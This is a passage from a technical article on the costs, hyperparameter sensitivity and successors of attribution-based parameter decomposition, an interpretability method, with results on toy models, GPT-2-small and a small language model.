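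Storing the components as outer products saves no memory if they are allowed full rank. Each pair of vectors holds 1,050 numbers and a rank-50 matrix needs 50 pairs, so a component with two such matrices takes 105,000 numbers, compared with 100,000 if the matrices are stored directly. With one pair per matrix, a component would take 2,100 numbers, and all 130 components would take 273,000.

For a network with a billion weights, 1,000 full-size components would contain a trillion numbers, or 4 terabytes. Training raises the total to 16 terabytes, because each number also needs a gradient and the two running averages kept by Adam, the training algorithm.

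A network that size could easily need more than 1,000 components. In the worst case, a network with *N* weights would need about *N* components. Each component contains *N* numbers, so APD would have to store about *N*² numbers, or 10¹⁸ for a network with a billion weights.

### Time

Computing the attributions takes one backward pass per output at every training step, in addition to the one that updates the components. For the network with 100 outputs, this adds 100 backward passes per step, or 4 million over 40,000 steps, which are used only to choose the components.

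A language model has one output for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each step would need 50,000 backward passes, even if APD considered only the prediction at a single position in the text. At a tenth of a second per pass, one step would take 83 minutes and 40,000 steps would take more than six years.

Braun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that random sampling might reduce the number of backward passes to one. The method would give each output a random sign, add the outputs up and take the gradient of the sum. Suppose removing a component changes one output by 3 and another by −3. The estimated effect on the sum is 0 if the signs match and 6 or −6 if they differ, so its square is 0 half the time and 36 the other half. The average is 18, the correct sum of squares (9 + 9), but any single estimate is badly wrong, and APD would have to rank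 components using such estimates.

### Would dictionary learning be cheaper?

Braun and colleagues argue that sparse dictionary learning might take as much compute as APD. Training a dictionary for one layer takes fairly little, but reverse engineering a network would require a dictionary for every layer, plus a way to find how the latents in successive layers connect. Nobody knows in advance how large the dictionaries should be. They suspect that a reasonably efficient version of APD would compare well, if dictionary learning can reverse engineer a network at all.

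They had no measurements to support this. The later decomposition of a four-layer language model allows a rough comparison, although it used a different method. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts, each 512 tokens (words or word fragments) long, for a total of about 13 billion tokens. Each of the transcoder runs they compared it with used 500 million, or about 1/26 as many. The transcoders' task was easier, because they covered only the layers of neurons and not the attention layers, and nobody had to connect their latents. Token counts also don't measure how much computation each token takes. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that dictionary learning needs more computation.

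Braun and colleagues had better support for their prediction that versions of APD could run with less compute. According to theories of computation in superposition, a network can hold many components without interference between them only if they have low rank or occupy few layers. Most of the parameters in full-size components would then be unnecessary.

### The published settings

The table shows the main settings for each APD experiment. The last column is the average number of features present in an input or, for the hand-coded network, the average number of functions switched on.

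| Network | Components | Training steps | Minimality weight | Simplicity weight | *p* | *k* | Average active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | – | 20,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.211 | 0.25 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 50 | 20,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 130 | 40,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 200 | 10,000 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1 |
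| 4 hand-coded functions | 4 | 200,000 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2217 | 0.2 |

The faithfulness loss had a weight of 0.1 for the hand-coded network and 1 for the others. The two networks with 100 functions also had a loss for matching hidden activations, with a weight of 1.

The simplicity weight ranges from 0.7 to 10 times the minimality weight across networks. This ratio may vary partly because the losses have different units. The minimality loss depends on the size of the outputs and the simplicity loss on the size of the weights, so the same balance can require different numbers in different networks. Braun and colleagues say that many of the differences in settings between experiments didn't come from rigorous tests, and expect more uniform settings to give similar results.

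### Which settings mattered

In their experience, the loss weights significantly affected the results, and *k* affected them somewhat less. The number of training steps, batch size, *p* and learning rate schedule usually made little difference.

Five months later, three of the same researchers were much harsher about *k* in the paper on stochastic parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues call *k* "hyper-sensitive" and say that APD recovers the right mechanisms only for a very narrow range of settings. The two accounts may be compatible, because in every APD experiment the researchers knew how many features were active on average. They could start with *k* near a good value and adjust it from there, which could have made it seem only moderately important.

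Even with this knowledge, there was no simple rule for choosing *k*. It was 28% above the average number of active features in the trained networks with 100 functions, but only half the average in the 40-feature model. Feature values in that model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and batch top-k tends to drop the smallest ones because they have the smallest attributions. The half of the features with values below 0.5 account for only an eighth of the total squared value, so leaving them out adds little error. If all the features were equally strong, leaving out half of them would remove half of the total squared value.

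Braun and colleagues noticed fewer problems with settings in their larger toy models and thought the sensitivity might go away at larger scales, because features interfere less when they have more dimensions. That may be true of wider networks, but APD did poorly on networks with three layers and failed on the toy model with an added identity matrix. Adding steps or layers therefore seems to have made APD harder to tune.

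### Tuning without a known answer

Testing every combination of five values each for *k* and the two main loss weights takes 125 training runs. Researchers working with a toy model can keep the result that best matches its known mechanisms, but a real network's mechanisms are unknown, so they can only compare losses. Total losses aren't comparable between runs with different loss weights, and a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct decomposition, as the false splits in earlier sections show.

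Bushnaq and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes in the 2025 paper. Researchers can require the decomposed network to perform almost as well as the original. They can also estimate how much error superposition should cause and reject settings that produce more than that. Another check is whether the decomposition finds mechanisms they already know. In a language model, the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, should split into one component per token. If a network has no known mechanisms, researchers can plant one by inserting an identity matrix between two steps, which a good decomposition should return as a single component.

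Such checks can rule out bad settings, but passing them doesn't prove that the remaining components are right. Settings that recover a planted identity matrix might still split a more complicated mechanism in the wrong places.

### What replaced each part

Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and their collaborators published APD's two main successors, stochastic parameter decomposition in June 2025 and adversarial parameter decomposition in spring 2026.

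| | APD | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it trains | Full-size components | Rank-1 pieces of single matrices | Rank-1 pieces of single matrices |
| How it finds the parts an input uses | Gradient attributions and batch top-k | A small trained network for each piece | One large trained network for all pieces |
| What happens to unused parts | Removed | Scaled by random amounts | Scaled by random and worst-case amounts |
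| How it keeps parts simple | Schatten norm | Rank limit | Rank limit and a penalty on frequent use |
| How the parts match the weights | Penalty on the difference | Penalty on the difference | Explicit remainder, kept small by a penalty |

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Using rank-1 pieces takes much less memory. For the one-layer network with 100 functions, Bushnaq and colleagues started with 100 pieces per matrix. Each piece takes 1,050 numbers, so the whole decomposition takes 210,000, compared with APD's 13 million. But researchers have to group the pieces afterwards.

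The method also replaces attributions and *k* with a learned "causal importance" between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay intact, and 0 means that it can be ablated by any amount. A small network with 16 neurons predicts this value from a single number, the strength of the incoming activations along the direction that the piece reads. Training then multiplies each piece by

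$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where *g* is the importance and *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 0.2 is therefore multiplied by a random number between 0.2 and 1. One loss penalizes any change this causes in the output, and another penalizes high importances, because otherwise the small networks could declare every piece essential.

A simple case shows how the weight of the importance penalty, β, takes over the role of *k*. Suppose that removing a piece completely changes the output by *e*, and that partial removal has a proportional effect. The average squared error is then *e*²(1 − *g*)²/3. Adding a penalty of β*g* and minimising the total gives

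$$g = 1 - \frac{3\beta}{2e^2}$$

or zero if this is negative. At β = 0.003, the value Bushnaq and colleagues used for the small toy model of superposition, a piece with an effect of 1 has an importance of 0.9955, and a piece with an effect below about 0.067 has an importance of zero. If β is 100 times smaller, the cutoff falls to 0.0067. The choice makes no practical difference if the real mechanisms have effects near 1 and the noise stays below 0.001. By contrast, changing *k* always changes how many components APD uses.

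Bushnaq and colleagues describe the method as much less sensitive to β than to *k*. Their β values still varied 600-fold between experiments, from 0.003 for the small toy model to 0.000005 for the three-layer network. Some of this variation reflects other differences, such as the exponent in the penalty, but researchers evidently can't reuse one network's value for another.

Random scaling also lets training correct components marked as unused. In the earlier example, two components contributed 1.6 and 1.4 to a weight of 3, and APD's minimality loss trained only the larger one. Under the new method, if the smaller component has an importance of zero, it is scaled by a random factor rather than removed. The average squared error is 1.4²/3, or about 0.65, and training can reduce it by changing either component. If the smaller component is needed, training can also raise its importance.

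The time per step no longer depends on the number of outputs. Besides running the target network, the method makes one pass with all the matrices scaled at random and one more per matrix with only that matrix scaled. The one-layer network therefore needs three extra passes, whereas APD needed 100 backward passes for its attributions alone. Training the one-layer network took 30,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for APD, but the two-layer network took 50,000, compared with APD's 10,000.

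Since every piece has rank 1, the method does not need a simplicity loss, which had worked against faithfulness by shrinking the components. An importance slightly below 1 does not shrink the piece. A value of 0.95 only means that the piece can lose up to 5% of its strength without much effect.

The new method's main result was that it succeeded on the three-layer network described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the improvement over APD to four changes: dropping *k*, training every piece on every input, dropping the simplicity loss and replacing the gradient attributions. They call this explanation a hypothesis. Because they made all four changes at once, it isn't clear how much each one helped.

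### Moving to transformers

The small importance networks have a weakness on text because each one processes a single position at a time. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If both occurrences of "bank" have the same representation, a piece must get the same importance at both, even though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". They added a small attention layer so that the importance at one position can depend on the others.

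With this change, they decomposed the toy induction transformer from earlier sections. Five of the six matrices they report on needed only one piece each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied, used 11. This matches the expected two-step mechanism, in which one layer depends on the result of another.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active pieces. For each athlete, suppressing one or two pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on the other sentence. Using so little text is risky because pieces that neither sentence needs can learn a computation that the original model never performed. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that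 the pieces couldn't depend on one another.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random ablation rarely finds the most damaging combination. In the earlier example of 1,000 unused components with small opposing effects, scaling all of them at random typically changes the output by about 0.09, compared with 5 in the worst case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of their language model without worst-case ablations, they found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the predictions worse than random.

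Adversarial parameter decomposition therefore searches for harmful combinations during training. An optimizer adjusts the multipliers of the unimportant pieces to maximize the error, while the main training adjusts the pieces to reduce it. The optimizer updates its multipliers three times per training step and keeps them from one batch to the next, which saves time and makes it harder for the optimizer to exploit accidental noise in a single text.

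The method also adds an explicit remainder for whatever the components leave out, so that together they always sum exactly to the original weights. Training treats the remainder as unimportant on every input, so random and worst-case ablations apply to it too. This prevents a problem in APD, where components that were never selected could contain complicated corrections.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the method to decompose 24 matrices, containing about 28 million weights, from their 67-million-parameter language model. They started with 38,912 pieces, which together have about 121 million parameters. The same number of full-size APD components would have had 1.1 trillion. The network that predicts the importances offsets part of this reduction. It is now a single transformer that takes activations from every layer and position as input, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million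 parameters, eight times as many as the language model has.

On average, 205 pieces were important at each position, about 2% of those that stayed in use. The table shows the model's prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) with different sets of pieces and without the remainder. The last column shows what share of its original training the target model had completed when it had the same error.

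| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the important pieces therefore loses the equivalent of 88% of the training. That is not obviously better than the loss of over 90% Bushnaq estimated for sparse autoencoders, although the decomposition replaces 24 matrices at once, while an autoencoder replaces the activations of a single layer.

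The decomposed model had limited resistance to worst-case ablation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the decomposition less robust than it should be and think a better search method during training would help.

Settings also remain a problem. According to the paper's advice to other researchers, the importance penalty and the two learning rates, one for the pieces and one for the adversarial optimizer, usually need the most tuning. The number of pieces matters less and is easier to choose than *k* was. Researchers can start with too many and check each piece's average importance after a trial run, which usually shows a sharp gap between the pieces in use and the dead ones.

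In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also explain why stochastic parameter decomposition had wrongly split the one-layer network's output matrix when the importance penalty was too high. They traced most of the splitting to a technical choice that let multipliers fall slightly below zero, and it largely disappeared once they kept the multipliers from going negative.

In September 2026, researchers applied an activation-grounded form of parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a language model more than 100 times as large as the one in the 2026 paper.
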